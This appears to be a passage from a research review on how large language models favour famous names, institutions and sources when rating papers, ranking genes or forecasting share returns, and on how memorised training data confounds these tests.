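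GPT-4o mini rated the papers about 0.39 points higher when they carried the names of leading male economists than when they listed no author. That increase was larger than the gap between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Random names had no detectable effect, so simply having a name on the paper doesn't explain the increase. Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3.3 also favoured famous names. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not, but all four models gave higher ratings to papers from MIT and Harvard.

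The random names didn't belong to anyone in economics, so this comparison can't separate the effect of being famous from the effect of being an economist. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study included less prominent economists, and that the models rated prominent economists higher than them too.

This preference is easier to defend than ranking an applicant higher for being named Michael Jordan, because a leading economist's papers probably are better than average. Some journals hide authors' names so that reviewers can't take an author's reputation into account, partly because human reviewers also favour famous authors.

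In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) of Roma Tre University tested the effect of famous names on scores in five fields. They had four older LLMs score abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including grammar and originality. They chose 20 famous researchers in each field and put each name on ten abstracts, 1,000 in all. In two further experiments, they attached invented CVs, either impressive or weak, to 500 other abstracts.

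Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than famous names or impressive CVs raised them. Llama3-8B, the smallest model, was the least affected overall. The result for famous names is weaker than it looks because the baseline prompt had no author and no condition used an unknown name.

The choice of abstracts is a bigger problem. Many scores were already at the maximum, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases only in the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for decreases only in the highest-scoring tenth. Scores at the extremes tend to move back towards the average after any change to the prompt, even an irrelevant one. Low scores would therefore tend to rise when a famous name appeared and high scores to fall when a weak CV appeared, even if the author's reputation had no effect. The researchers ran each experiment twice at temperature zero and got identical results, which rules out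 random variation between runs but not this effect. Adding an unknown name to the same low-scoring abstracts would have shown how much of the increase was due to fame.

### Prestige without a name

Describing an author as eminent can raise a paper's rating even when the description doesn't identify anyone. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, had five recent LLMs rate 600 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The author line described either "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" or a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. The senior description raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points in four of the models, including 0.5 for claude-opus-5, but not in gpt-5.6-sol. Some of the effect of a famous name may therefore be one that any sign of eminence would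 produce.

The average increase is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report it as 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another, although the prompt and input should be the same in both.

They also varied how much of the paper the models could read. The gap between the two descriptions was 0.39 points with only the abstract, 0.32 with the introduction added, and 0.32 with the first nine pages. A rational ranker should rely less on reputation as the evidence improves. The small initial drop is consistent with that, but the lack of any further drop isn't, unless the models got little information about a paper's quality from the extra pages.

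Whole-number ratings can hide a preference. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs review 252 papers, changing one detail about the author at a time. When only the university differed, Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same rating in 94.2% of comparisons. The researchers then calculated average ratings to two decimal places, weighting each possible rating by the probability the model assigned to it. The higher-ranked university received the higher average in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. These percentages count even a difference of a hundredth of a point, so they show the direction of the preference but not its size. A system that ranked papers by these averages would put the version from the higher-ranked university first most of the time.

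In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) found almost no effect of affiliation. Two open models reviewed 165 manuscripts three times under each of three conditions: no affiliation, a prestigious one, and an invented, obscure one. The average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08 for Pixtral-Large. But these models also hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. When they read only the text, their averages stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers, while human averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. Scores this similar, like Claude's uniform ratings of job applicants, are weak evidence about whether a model has a preference.

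*Prestige over merit* (2025), by contrast, found that identical papers faced a significantly higher risk of rejection when they came from low-prestige institutions, although the LLM's quality scores differed only modestly. A modest difference in score can decide the outcome for a paper close to the acceptance threshold. The finding is compatible with the 3% weight that affiliation received in the recommendation pilot, where affiliation had little to add because the venue, h-indices and citations conveyed much of the same information about prestige.

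### The same article from another publisher

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, studied publisher names. They paraphrased a paper's title and abstract in two ways, labelled each version with a different venue, and asked 12 LLMs at temperature zero which belonged on a university reading list. The models chose the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers, but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers.

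The value of NEJM's name depended on the text, so a fixed bonus for famous names can't explain the result. This dependence is reasonable because NEJM's editors are better judges of drug trials than of image recognition. Similarly, when choosing between online shops, the models picked Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics but 51% for groceries. Some choices were less sensible. For papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation.

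GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the article carried the organisation's name, but only 53% when it carried its X handle, presumably because the model was less likely to connect the handle with the organisation.

Khan and colleagues also replaced names with credentials. Models consistently preferred venues with a higher H5-index (the h-index for papers a venue published in the past five years), but they used other figures less consistently. GPT-4.1 Mini preferred news sources with fewer followers when comparing sources directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between articles. Models also treated a source's founding year differently from its age, although the two convey the same information.

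The paraphrased papers were designed to be near-ties. A second experiment used real news articles about 3,855 events. For each event, the models chose which of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source, best met journalistic standards. Showing the models the sources changed their choices substantially, and swapping the source labels changed them again. Right-leaning articles did better when labelled with the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Source names therefore affect the models' choices even when the texts are not exact ties, although three professional reports of the same event may still be close in quality.

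Familiarity alone doesn't explain which outlets the models preferred. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News ranked low even though it appeared with the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high. These counts don't distinguish praise from criticism, so the result fits the idea that a name's reputation matters as well as its frequency.

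Results for small models differ between the studies. Khan and colleagues found that smaller models had weaker preferences between sources, and Llama3-8B was the least affected model in the Roma Tre experiment. Small models have probably learned less about which names are prestigious. In Jinadu and colleagues' paper-recommendation study, however, the small models changed their choices most. Noise may be part of the reason, because the other two studies set the temperature to zero and this one did not. Its prompts also included h-indices and citation counts, which a small model can use even if it has no information about the authors from training. Qwen 2.5 7B chose inflated papers 1.43 times as often as chance, so at least one small model probably responded to these metrics.

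## Checking named rankings against known outcomes

To find out whether names make a ranking more accurate, researchers need known outcomes against which the masked and named versions can score differently, such as the genes that research has tied to a trait or the returns that shares later earned. The approved drug targets that Cuccarese used couldn't show a difference in accuracy, because both versions found all of them.

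Checking against known outcomes can easily make the named ranking look more accurate than it is. If the outcomes appeared in the model's training data, the model can recall them once it sees the names, and its accuracy is then weak evidence of how well it ranks candidates whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The known outcomes may also come mostly from famous candidates, because those are the ones people have studied.

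### Finding the gene behind a variant

The V2G study by Baichoo and colleagues shows both problems unusually clearly. Its task comes from genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's DNA to find variants associated with a trait such as high LDL cholesterol. Most of these variants lie outside protein-coding DNA and probably work by changing the activity of a nearby gene. The nearest gene is a reasonable guess, but it can be wrong. For example, obesity-associated variants at the gene FTO act on a more distant gene, IRX3.

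The V2G system gathers evidence about each gene near a variant and combines it into a score between 0 and 1. GPT-5.2 then ranks the candidate genes, typically about four. The prompt lists them from highest to lowest score and gives each gene's name, score and up to three yes-or-no flags (for instance, whether the gene's activity varies with nearby DNA variants). An answer is correct if it matches the reference gene, which comes from a list experts compiled from the literature.

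The main comparison covers 135 loci (places in the genome) where the system had found the reference gene by itself and the Open Targets database also had a prediction. Every LLM prompt named the trait.

| How the top gene was chosen | Share of loci with the correct gene first |
|---|---|
| Nearest gene | 61.5% |
| Highest evidence score, no LLM | 71.1% |
| Open Targets' prediction | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with names, scores and flags | 79.3% |
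| GPT-5.2 with names and flags, in shuffled order | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with names only, in shuffled order | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with each name moved to another gene's evidence | 28.4% |

Adding GPT-5.2 to the evidence score corrected the top gene at 11 loci and did not replace a correct top gene at any locus. A paired test counts only the loci where exactly one of the two methods is right. If neither method were better, the same method would be right at all 11 with a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001.

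The gain almost certainly came from remembered facts about the genes. Baichoo and colleagues trained two conventional statistical models on the same scores and flags, and both did worse than picking the highest score. At all 135 loci where the highest-scoring gene was wrong and GPT-5.2 chose correctly with the full prompt, it also chose correctly with the names-only prompt.

The names-only prompt's lead over the full prompt is less certain. The researchers compared three pairs of runs, and only one pair differed significantly on the 135 loci. The lead is clearer on a wider set of 182 loci that includes those Open Targets doesn't cover (83.9% against 75.8%). The full prompt ran in June and the others in October, but a general improvement in the model doesn't explain the lead. When the researchers repeated the full prompt in October, it scored only 75.6% on the 135 loci.

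None of these prompts hid the names while keeping the evidence, which would have directly measured how much names add to accuracy. With the names hidden, GPT-5.2 would have had little to use except the score, so its accuracy would probably have been close to the score's own 71.1%. By that rough estimate, showing the names raised accuracy by about eight percentage points.

### APOB under the different prompts

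In the earlier LDL cholesterol example, the evidence score ranked TDRD15 above APOB mainly because TDRD15 is closer to the variant (31,000 DNA letters away, compared with 111,000). To make the swapped prompt, the researchers swapped the gene names and kept the rest of each row the same.

| Score shown | Gene in the original prompt | Gene in the swapped prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | TDRD15 | APOB |
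| 0.78 | APOB | LDAH |
| 0.34 | LDAH | GDF7 |
| 0.02 | GDF7 | TDRD15 |

GPT-5.2 ranked APOB first under the original prompt, and again when the prompt contained only the trait and the four gene names. APOB's position in the second prompt is unlikely to explain that result. The gene came first in the shuffled list, but across all the loci the model chose the first gene in a shuffled list about as often as chance would predict.

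APOB also came first under the swapped prompt, but it had both the right name and the top score there, so this locus can't show which of them mattered.

One reason GPT-5.2 gave for choosing APOB was a "lipid eQTL", meaning a variant that affects the gene's activity in some tissue relevant to fats. The prompt hadn't mentioned any tissue, and GPT-5.2 apparently inferred this from the name of the trait. A reader could easily have mistaken the inference for a retrieved measurement.

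### A displayed score held the model to the top row

At other loci, the effects of the name and the score can be distinguished, and the score usually had more influence. Across all 296 test loci, GPT-5.2 ranked the top row of the swapped prompt first 78–80% of the time, regardless of which gene's name was in that row.

GPT-5.2's 28.4% accuracy in the swapped condition reflects how closely it followed the displayed score, not how useful the evidence was. The swap always moved the original top gene off the top row, and that gene was the correct answer at 71.1% of the 135 loci. A model that always chose the top row could therefore have been right at no more than about 29% of loci.

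GPT-5.2 followed the scores just as closely when the rows were right as when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong. With correct rows, it kept the top candidate at 84–87% of the 296 loci, but it chose the same gene at only 47–48% without the scores and their order. Following the scores isn't foolish, since the prompt presents them as the output of a scoring pipeline.

This anchoring (the pull of a displayed value on a later judgement) did the most harm at 114 loci where the system had failed to find the reference gene. The benchmark had added the missing gene at the bottom of the list with a placeholder score. GPT-5.2 picked that gene 59.4% of the time from the names alone but only 7.6% of the time when the scores were shown, so it evidently had the relevant information but mostly didn't use it.

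Qwen3-32B, an open model, was more extreme, moving a different gene to the top only once in 1,480 decisions. Its accuracy was therefore identical to the score's, at 71.1%. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the model was weighing the evidence competently. Baichoo and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model departs from the order it receives, which would show that Qwen3-32B almost never changed the top gene.

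Name-driven promotion by GPT-5.2 mostly improved the rankings here, at least when judged against the reference genes. At the 182 loci where the system had found the reference gene, the model changed the top candidate in 142 decisions. It promoted a reference gene in 120 of those and never replaced a candidate that was already correct.

The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the anchoring. The full prompt printed the scores, sorted the genes by them and described the candidates as "pre-scored", while the names-only prompt did none of this. The flags can't be responsible, because the model did equally well on the 135 loci with and without the flags. Shuffling the rows but leaving the scores visible would separate the effect of position from the effect of the scores.

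The result seems to conflict with Zhang and Li's finding that Claude models often gave the textbook answer about a gene even when the data contradicted it. But their models had to analyse raw measurements, while V2G supplied a sorted list with scores, which is very close to a proposed answer. Kawada and Kellis found that LLMs give too little weight to their own initial leaning once somebody proposes an answer. If this explains the difference, a table with an overall score column should lead to less name-driven promotion than a table of separate measurements, even with the same model and names.

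### Reference genes that are also famous genes

Baichoo and colleagues include a baseline that tests how well a gene's fame alone predicts the correct answer. It counts how often each gene was the correct answer among the benchmark's 548 training loci, for any trait, and ranks the test candidates by that count, with ties broken alphabetically. The method uses no evidence about the variant and does not depend on the trait in question.

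It picked the reference gene at 63.7% of the 135 loci, slightly more often than choosing the nearest gene did. Over all 296 test loci it reached 65.9%, while GPT-5.2 with the full prompt reached 48.6%. This comparison is unfair to GPT-5.2 because it includes the 114 loci where the benchmark put the answer at the bottom of the list. On the other 182, GPT-5.2 scored higher, 75.3% to 66.5%.

Counting works because the same genes recur as answers. About half of the test loci share a reference gene with some training locus. This is partly real biology, since a gene that controls blood fats may well affect several traits. But scientists also find it easier to argue for a gene they already understand, and experts compiling a list from the literature can include only genes that somebody has written about. When nobody has studied the gene responsible, its locus is either left out of the benchmark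 or included with a better-known gene as the answer. In the second case, a model that wrongly promotes the better-known gene is scored as correct.

Given gene names, GPT-5.2 did much better than the counting method, so it must have used the trait rather than simply choosing the most familiar gene. Still, 548 loci give only a crude measure of fame. A prompt with the gene names but no trait would show how much of the 86.4% could come from a preference for famous genes.

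On the 97 loci whose combination of gene and trait never occurs in the benchmark's training portion, the names-only prompt scored 83.2%. This rules out leakage from that portion, but not the more important kind, because GPT-5.2's own training data probably included much of the literature the answers came from.

Some outside evidence suggests that the reference genes reflect biology as well as fame. Baichoo and colleagues checked each gene against records of mutant mice and inherited human diseases to see whether it affects the same organ system as the trait. The reference gene did at 88% of loci, compared with 62% for another candidate chosen at random from the same locus. When GPT-5.2 disagreed with the reference, its choice affected the trait's organ system no more often than a random candidate did, so there is no sign that the model was finding genes the experts had missed. But the records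 come partly from research on well-known genes, so they can't completely separate fame from correctness.

### Trading on headlines about "Blahblahblah"

Share returns are a fairer benchmark in one respect, because every listed company has them, whether or not it is famous. But the model may have memorized those returns during training.

*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) is one of the earliest systematic tests of this problem, according to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026). The researchers gave GPT-3.5, now long obsolete, news headlines from 2015 to 2022 and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They then simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news, holding each position for about a day. They repeated both steps with the names of companies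 and of products such as the Xbox replaced by "Blahblahblah".

They distinguish two ways in which a name can affect the results, using the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow". The headline is neither good nor bad. A model that remembers that those earnings were poor may nevertheless call it bad news. This is look-ahead bias, in which the model uses specific knowledge of what happened just after the headline. Another model may remember only that Google did well in 2019 and call it good news. Glasserman and Lin call this the distraction effect, and define it broadly enough to cover every other way in which knowing the company changes the answer. The comparison measures the sum of the two:

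*return with names − return without names = look-ahead bias + distraction effect*

GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so look-ahead bias should be possible only before then. The table gives average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percent) for two collections of headlines.

| Headlines | Period | With names | Without names | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
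| Collected from the web | Before cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Before cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web | After cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Before the cutoff, hiding the names increased the returns. Since remembering the next day's price movement could only have helped, Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction lowered returns more than look-ahead bias raised them.

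Some knowledge of the future doesn't help with a one-day trade. GPT-3.5 rated a headline about Pfizer's agreement to buy Allergan as bad for Allergan when the headline used the company's real name, but good when "Blahblahblah" replaced it. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but fell after the deal collapsed six months later. The model may have drawn on training data about the collapse. Under the definitions above, this counts as distraction, even though the information came from after the headline.

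After the cutoff, neither difference was statistically significant. Glasserman and Lin take this as a sign that most of the earlier distraction came from knowledge of the future. The web headlines fit that explanation because the difference there changed direction. In the Thomson Reuters data, however, the advantage of hiding names roughly doubled, from 3.1 to 6.2 basis points, and lost significance because the sample fell from 1,695 trading days to 314.

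### Why size mattered

GPT-3.5 was more willing to take a position on large companies. Before the cutoff, the average market value was $35 billion for companies it recommended buying, $42 billion for those it recommended betting against, and $18 billion for the other companies in the news. The same pattern appeared after the cutoff, when look-ahead bias couldn't explain it. Glasserman and Lin suggest that the model made a definite call more readily when it had more background on the company. News about large companies may also be clearer, and comparing the sizes of the companies it picked from anonymised headlines would help to distinguish these explanations.

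Hiding names also seemed to help more with larger companies. The Thomson Reuters headlines cover only the S&P 500, where the typical company was about 20 times as large as in the web collection. Before the cutoff, anonymising strengthened the link between GPT-3.5's calls and the next return by a third for the Thomson Reuters headlines, but by only 7% for the web headlines.

The Thomson Reuters results also suggest that names hurt performance by adding many nearly worthless trades, rather than by turning good trades into bad ones. On about 10% of the headlines from before the cutoff, GPT-3.5 took a position when it saw the name but stayed neutral without it. It was right and wrong on these almost equally often, and its gains when right were about as large as its losses when wrong. Based on the published averages, these extra trades earned roughly 4 basis points each, compared with 15 for the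 trades it made in both versions.

### What newer models remember about share prices

GPT-3.5 gained little from its memory of the markets, but later models can recall much more. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 with 2,000 questions about 2022 and early 2023, such as what Nvidia's closing price was on a given day. Average scores ranged from 85% for prices to 93% for the effects of particular events.

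They also ran five published trading systems on GPT-4o in two half-year periods, one before its training cutoff and one after. The overall market rose by about 13.5% in both, but the systems' returns were between 50% and 72% lower in the later period. Memory of the earlier period could plausibly explain the drop, but 2021 may also have been easier to trade than 2024 despite the similar market returns. The systems were given company names in both periods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the names.

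Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured memory one company and one day at a time. They gave Llama-3.3-70B nothing except a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day or whether the model didn't know. Their measure of recall is the probability the model assigned to a definite answer:

*recall = P(up) + P(down)*

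The model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999 for Kodak on 29 July 2020. The US government had just announced a $765 million loan for Kodak to make drug ingredients, and the shares rose as much as 318% that day. Recall was at least 0.95 for 23% of the cases from before the model's December 2023 cutoff. It was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 cases from 2024.

These answers were informative even though the model had seen no news. A confident "up" was associated with a next-day return about 0.26 percentage points higher than no answer.

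Gao and colleagues then asked whether such memories leak into forecasts that are supposed to rest on a headline. They describe a forecast as

*forecast = what the headline supports + γ × recall × surprise*

where the surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the headline, and γ measures how much of its memory the model puts into the forecast. If γ is above zero, forecasts should look most accurate where recall is strongest. They did. Normally, one step up in the model's verdict (from neutral to good, say) went with a next-day return 0.21 points higher, and a typical increase in recall added another 0.07 points.

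The extra accuracy disappeared in 2024, which the paper counts as confirmation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because recall was almost exactly zero for every company that year, so it varied too little to predict anything. The days a model recalls best may also be days with unusually clear news, which could also explain the extra accuracy. The model's forecasts without a headline are better evidence of memory.

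Masking only partly solves this problem. Many readers could still identify the company in the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients" if "Kodak" were removed. Gao and colleagues also cite work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who found that LLMs often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, and that neither masking nor instructions to ignore later information prevented this.

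### Names before and after the training cutoff

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) came closest to separating useful knowledge from remembered outcomes. LLM agents decided whether to trade 56 large US stocks just before 598 earnings announcements. They saw recent headlines, prices and other information from before the decision, once with the company named and once with names and dates masked. Wang then separated the results for announcements before and after each model's training cutoff.

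The largest effect occurred in an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash that reasoned in several steps. Returns are in basis points per announcement.

| | Before the training cutoff | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, with names | 58% | 45% |
| Return with names | +32.6 | −25.5 |
| Advantage of names over masking, adjusted for market trends | +30.3 | −22.0 |

The advantage from names before the cutoff is well outside what chance would produce, with a 95% interval from 16.5 to 46.2. After the cutoff, the interval runs from −44.9 to +0.2, so names either hurt performance or had little effect. Anyone who had tested this agent only on announcements from before the cutoff would have concluded that names make it a better trader.

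Several agents did not show this pattern. For the other three models that covered all the announcements, names changed the result by at most 7 basis points, whether before or after the cutoff. A simpler Gemini agent, which read the headlines and decided in one step, did better with names in both periods. Wang ran each model only once, so some differences between agents may be noise.

A model can also remember outcomes without using that memory in its predictions. When GPT-5.6 Luna received only the ticker and the dates, it predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of the announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of those after. With only 137 announcements in the later group, that drop could be chance. But 59.2% is too high for guessing, and the model chose to trade on 173 announcements, all from before the cutoff. When the same model received the names along with all the other information,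 it never got more than 54% of the directions right. It seems to have used its memory less when it had other information, much as GPT-5.2 did with the gene scores.

Wang's second experiment is closer to a ranking. After 409 sharp falls that followed bad news, the agents estimated each stock's risk of falling another 10%. An agent's score is the probability that it gave a higher risk to a stock that fell another 10% than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini's four-step agent scored 0.62 with names and 0.58 without. On the falls from 2020 alone, it scored 0.73 with names and 0.57 without, which suggests that the model remembered how particular companies fared in the pandemic crash.

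Names also tended to improve the agents' choice of which fallen stocks to buy, and this benefit didn't consistently fade after the cutoff. Wang suggests that an agent may do better when it knows what kind of company has fallen, which would be a legitimate use of a name. The evidence is thin, though. After each model's cutoff, names raised the 20-day return on purchases by 2.4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 4.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

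Other trading results don't show a reliable benefit from names, even where memory could have helped. In the Chinese share-trading tests by Zhu and colleagues, nine of the ten periods overlapped with the main model's training data. When the model could look up market data, its median return was −2.11% with real tickers and dates and −1.83% with both masked.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test of whether names improve future rankings would have the model rank the same candidates from the same figures twice, once with names and once with codes. It would then compare both rankings with outcomes that occurred after the model's training ended. With earlier outcomes, the named ranking could be more accurate simply because the model had learned those outcomes in training.

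| | Outcomes before the cutoff | Outcomes after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Named ranking is more accurate | Remembered outcomes, useful knowledge, or both | Useful knowledge |
| Masked ranking is more accurate | Distraction outweighs both | Distraction outweighs useful knowledge |

Masking names is not enough to make old data a safe test. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* calls replacing tickers the minimum safeguard. A model may still identify a masked company or draw on training data about how the whole market moved that month. The safest design is to collect the rankings before the outcomes exist. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) takes this approach to economic statistics, asking LLMs to estimate them before their official release. Researchers who can't wait can choose an older model with a documented cutoff and test it on later outcomes. This is consistent with *Large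 Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists that treats leakage as manageable through the choice of model and research design.

The outcome also has to measure the quality of the ranking. In the masked trading tests by Zhu and colleagues, the model Qwen3.6-Plus made an average return of 70.3%, but 71.0 points of it came from the market's rise and from favouring broad types of share that did well. Its choice of individual companies contributed −0.7 points. In a comparison of raw profits, a name effect could therefore look beneficial only because it pushed a model towards a sector that happened to do well.

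Wang's experiment meets most of these requirements, but it is small. Only 75 of the main announcements and 53 of the falls came after every model's cutoff, and no agent made money reliably on either group. A study would need far more cases to detect a modest effect of names. Suppose exactly one of the two rankings puts the right candidate first in 10% of cases, and the named ranking is the correct one in 60% of those. The study would then need about 190 cases in which only one ranking is right, or roughly 1,900 cases in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

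For genes, even discoveries made after the cutoff will favour famous names, because scientists decide which genes to test next and often choose ones they have heard of. A fair answer key would come from experiments that test every candidate at a locus.

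## Tests of what recognition itself contributes

Hiding a name removes familiarity, remembered facts and reputation all at once, so comparing masked and named rankings can't show which of them promoted a candidate. The cause affects whether the promotion was a mistake. GPT-5.2 had a good reason to move APOB up when it recalled what the protein does, but how often "APOB" appears in biology papers would have been a poor reason.

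### Fame as a clue to size

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, separated the influence of fame from that of facts by asking questions with a right answer, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten attributes, including the heights of buildings, the heat of peppers and the enrolment of universities. They also asked each model for the underlying figures. Comparing the figures a model gave was consistently more accurate than asking it to compare the entities directly.

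Fame often points to the right answer in such questions. Everest is famous because it is the tallest mountain, so a model that picks it may know its height or only its name. To separate the two, Lehmann and colleagues recorded four things about each pair:

- whether the larger entity had more page views
- whether it came first in the prompt
- whether its name was more closely associated with words such as "longest"
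- whether the model's own figures made it the larger one

Four yes-or-no answers give 16 combinations. The researchers found the rarest combination for each prompt and sampled the same number of pairs from each of the others. In the resulting subset, each cue is right exactly half the time, and knowing one cue doesn't help predict the other three.

They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

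*risk ratio = share correct when the cue points the right way / share correct when it points the wrong way*

Suppose a model is asked which of two rivers is longer, and it is right 60% of the time when the longer river is the more famous one and 50% of the time when it is the less famous one. The ratio of these accuracies is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. The model picks the more famous river 60% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, which averages 55%, so a ratio of 1.2 is a fairly mild lean toward the more famous river.

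The ratios for popularity were about 1.1 to 1.25 in both small and large models. Word association had a slightly weaker effect. Order had the strongest effect of the three surface cues in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. The ratio for the model's own figures rose with model size, to about 1.5 in the largest models.

The popularity effect probably reflects a rule of thumb that more famous things are bigger, which is often true, rather than a simple pull towards famous names. Half the prompts asked for the smaller entity, and always naming the more famous one would be wrong on those prompts whenever it was also the larger. Under the published definition of the cue, that habit would raise the ratio on one half of the prompts and lower it on the other, so the two changes should roughly cancel.

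Lehmann and colleagues also compared answers that matched only the model's own figures with answers that matched only surface cues such as fame. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two figures was about 0.8 standard deviations larger when the answer matched the figures. In the 1-billion-parameter models, there was almost no difference (0.04). So the larger models relied on surface cues mostly when their figures were close together, while the smallest relied on them regardless of the gap.

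Step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points. It raised the agreement between their answers and their own figures by about as much, though that agreement remained well below 100%. In many of the written traces, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce figures to support it.

The models supplied all of these figures from memory rather than from the prompt, so the study is limited as evidence about ranking from a table. Fame can serve as a clue when a model only partly recalls the length of the Danube, but the clue is unnecessary when the prompt gives the length. The study also started from the most viewed entities of each type, so it mostly compared famous names with somewhat less famous ones.

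### Famous wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied the fame of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. When they made all three wrong options more famous than the right one, 99.8% of errors went to an option more famous than the correct answer, but almost any error would do so under that design.

Accuracy is more informative, and on one set of questions it depended on the model.

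| Model | Random wrong options | Wrong options all more famous | Wrong options all less famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Famous wrong answers lowered the scores of the two stronger models by six or seven points but did not lower the small model's score. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous option can be easier to rule out when it has little to do with the question, which may hide some of the effect.

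Another version of the test gives a cleaner estimate. The options were one famous wrong name, two obscure wrong names and "none of the above", which was correct. The models chose the famous name 34% of the time and the correct answer 11% of the time. The two obscure names averaged 27.5% each, so the famous name was about 1.2 times as likely to be chosen as an obscure one. The models picked the famous name three times as often as the correct answer, a gap that Abdallah and colleagues emphasise, but most of it reflects a tendency to avoid "none of the above". As in the river questions, the models had no data to consult.

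### Measuring recognition

Studies of name-driven promotion need some way to tell which names a model recognises. Most use a proxy.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | Readers' interest in an entity | Entities without a page, and differences among obscure ones |
| Search hits | Web pages that contain the name | Other things with the same name, and whether the pages existed when the model was trained |
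| Mentions in training text | How often the model met the name | Whether the model retained anything about it |
| The model's own claim to recognise a name | What the model reports | False claims, such as those Wang and Song got for invented people |
| NameRank | The share of 36 models that can state a true, specific fact | What one particular model knows, and whether the fact is flattering |

Page views indicate large differences in how often names appear in training text better than small ones. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) checked this directly, using the published training text of the OLMo models. The researchers counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The rank correlation between mentions and page views averaged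 0.76. However, the sample was the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned entities of each type, and leaving out the middle inflates a correlation. The correlation was only 0.41 among the most mentioned entities and 0.10 among the least mentioned.

When Mozafari and colleagues asked the larger OLMo model which of two entities was more popular, its answers matched the number of mentions slightly more closely than page views did. This shows that a model's answers can reflect, to some extent, how famous a name is. Mozafari and colleagues did not ask which entity was better, so the result doesn't show that the model rates more famous entities higher.

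Some researchers combine several proxies. *KGHaluBench* (2026), for example, uses an entity's page views, page length, and number of links and database entries. Such combinations still measure the public record rather than the model's recognition of the entity.

NameRank, the measure developed in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tests models directly. Each of 36 models receives a name with a short description, such as a job and a field, and says what it knows. Another LLM then judges the replies by the strict standard described earlier. The score is a simple proportion:

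*NameRank = number of models that recognise the entity / 36*

A score of 0.12 means that about four models recognised the entity. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, working researchers 0.40, and named machine-learning methods 0.92. Invented people and products scored 0.02 or less. Invented papers reached 0.06, because models can sometimes make good guesses from a descriptive title.

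Citation counts and h-indices each explained only about a fifth of the variation in researchers' scores. This is another reason that sorting authors by h-index, as Jinadu and colleagues did in their appendix, can't replace a test of whether a model recognises them.

Because a name can be familiar to a model that fails this test, NameRank can't detect familiarity on its own.

### Signals for known and unknown names

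Familiarity may be easier to find inside the model. As an LLM processes text, it passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, analysed these lists with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break them into components whose meaning is easier to recognise. They studied two sizes of Gemma 2 and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B.

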